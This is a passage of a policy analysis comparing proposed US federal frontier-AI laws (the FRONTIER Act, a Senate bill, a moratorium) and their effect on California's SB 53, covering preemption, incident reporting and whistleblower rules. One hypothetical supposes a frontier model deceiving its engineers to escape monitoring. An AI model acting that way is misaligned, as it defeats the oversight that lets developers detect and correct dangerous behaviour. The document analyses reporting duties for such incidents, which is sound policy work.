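Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but supported the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects that the bill preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53 could partly fill the whistleblower gap, because the federal bar concerns disclosures by developers and does not mention protections for their employees.

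On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions that would keep stronger state laws in force. The bill would then set a federal minimum instead of a maximum, and developers would lose much of what they stood to gain from it.

### The Senate talks and the end of the session

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a September Reuters report on separate Senate talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws it would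 displace.

They also disagreed about who should test the models. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly voiced concerns. Gold still considered the Senate bill the most likely route to a law in 2026.

The House was not moving quickly either. By September 17, 11 AI bills had passed committees but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's record of the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

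By early December, a month after the November 3 midterm elections, Congress had still passed no frontier-AI law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse then. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### SB 53 under a moratorium, a ceiling and a floor

Suppose a frontier model being tested by a large San Francisco developer deceives the company's engineers to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 currently requires the company to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The table compares how three possible federal laws would affect that duty and the rest of SB 53: a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and a version of that act that let states impose stricter requirements.

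| SB 53 | Moratorium | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California can't enforce the duty, and no federal duty replaces it. | A federal framework replaces it for companies that meet the federal size test. | Both duties apply. One document could probably satisfy both. |
| Transparency report | California can't enforce the duty, and no federal duty replaces it. | A federal report replaces it. | Both duties apply. |
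| Incident reports | The company need not tell any government about the deception. | The company reports to the Commerce Department. | The company reports to both governments, unless California accepts the federal report. |
| Whistleblower rules | Unclear | They probably survive. | They survive. |

SB 53 would remain law during a moratorium, and California could enforce it again once the moratorium ended. The state might then try to penalize the company for failing to report the deception years earlier. It would probably lose, because a moratorium can satisfy *Murphy* only by giving developers a federal right to operate free of state AI rules, and that right should protect what they did while the moratorium lasted.

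The ceiling would take away California's control, but the developer would still be regulated. For the biggest companies, the FRONTIER Act is in several ways stricter than SB 53. Outsiders would check their compliance every year, and penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation. Companies would have to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires them to report these only if they cause death or injury. California's attorney general could also choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal penalties. Because states would volunteer, this would not breach the anti-commandeering rule. Rubenstein describes such partnerships within a national framework, known as cooperative federalism, as one way for Congress to design AI policy.

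Some companies, however, would no longer have to publish a safety framework. For example, a developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI development spending over three years is large enough to need a framework under SB 53, but falls short of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test. The ceiling would prevent California from requiring the developer to publish a framework, and the federal government would not require one.

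A ceiling would also limit what California does next. The state's November recommendations included baseline safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act would clearly bar a state testing requirement for catastrophic risks. Safety standards and shutdown orders are not among the Act's three areas, so California could argue that it may still adopt them. Developers would respond that such rules conflict with the federal system for judging risks and suspending models. If California won that argument, it could still dictate companies' safeguards, which developers would probably dislike more than the requirement to publish safety plans that Congress had barred the state from imposing.

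If the federal law set only a floor, the developer would have to meet both federal and state rules. The added paperwork might be modest, because California could accept a federal standard for incident reports and Illinois would accept an equivalent federal law in place of its whole act. The company with $600 million in revenue would still need a framework under California law.

A floor could also protect SB 53 from the dormant Commerce Clause, but only if Congress explicitly permitted states to burden interstate commerce. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down New Hampshire's restriction on sending hydroelectric power out of the state, even though a federal statute preserved the state's "lawful authority" over those exports. The Court held that this wording left valid state laws in place but did not authorize otherwise invalid ones. A clause that merely preserved stronger state AI laws could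 fail in the same way.
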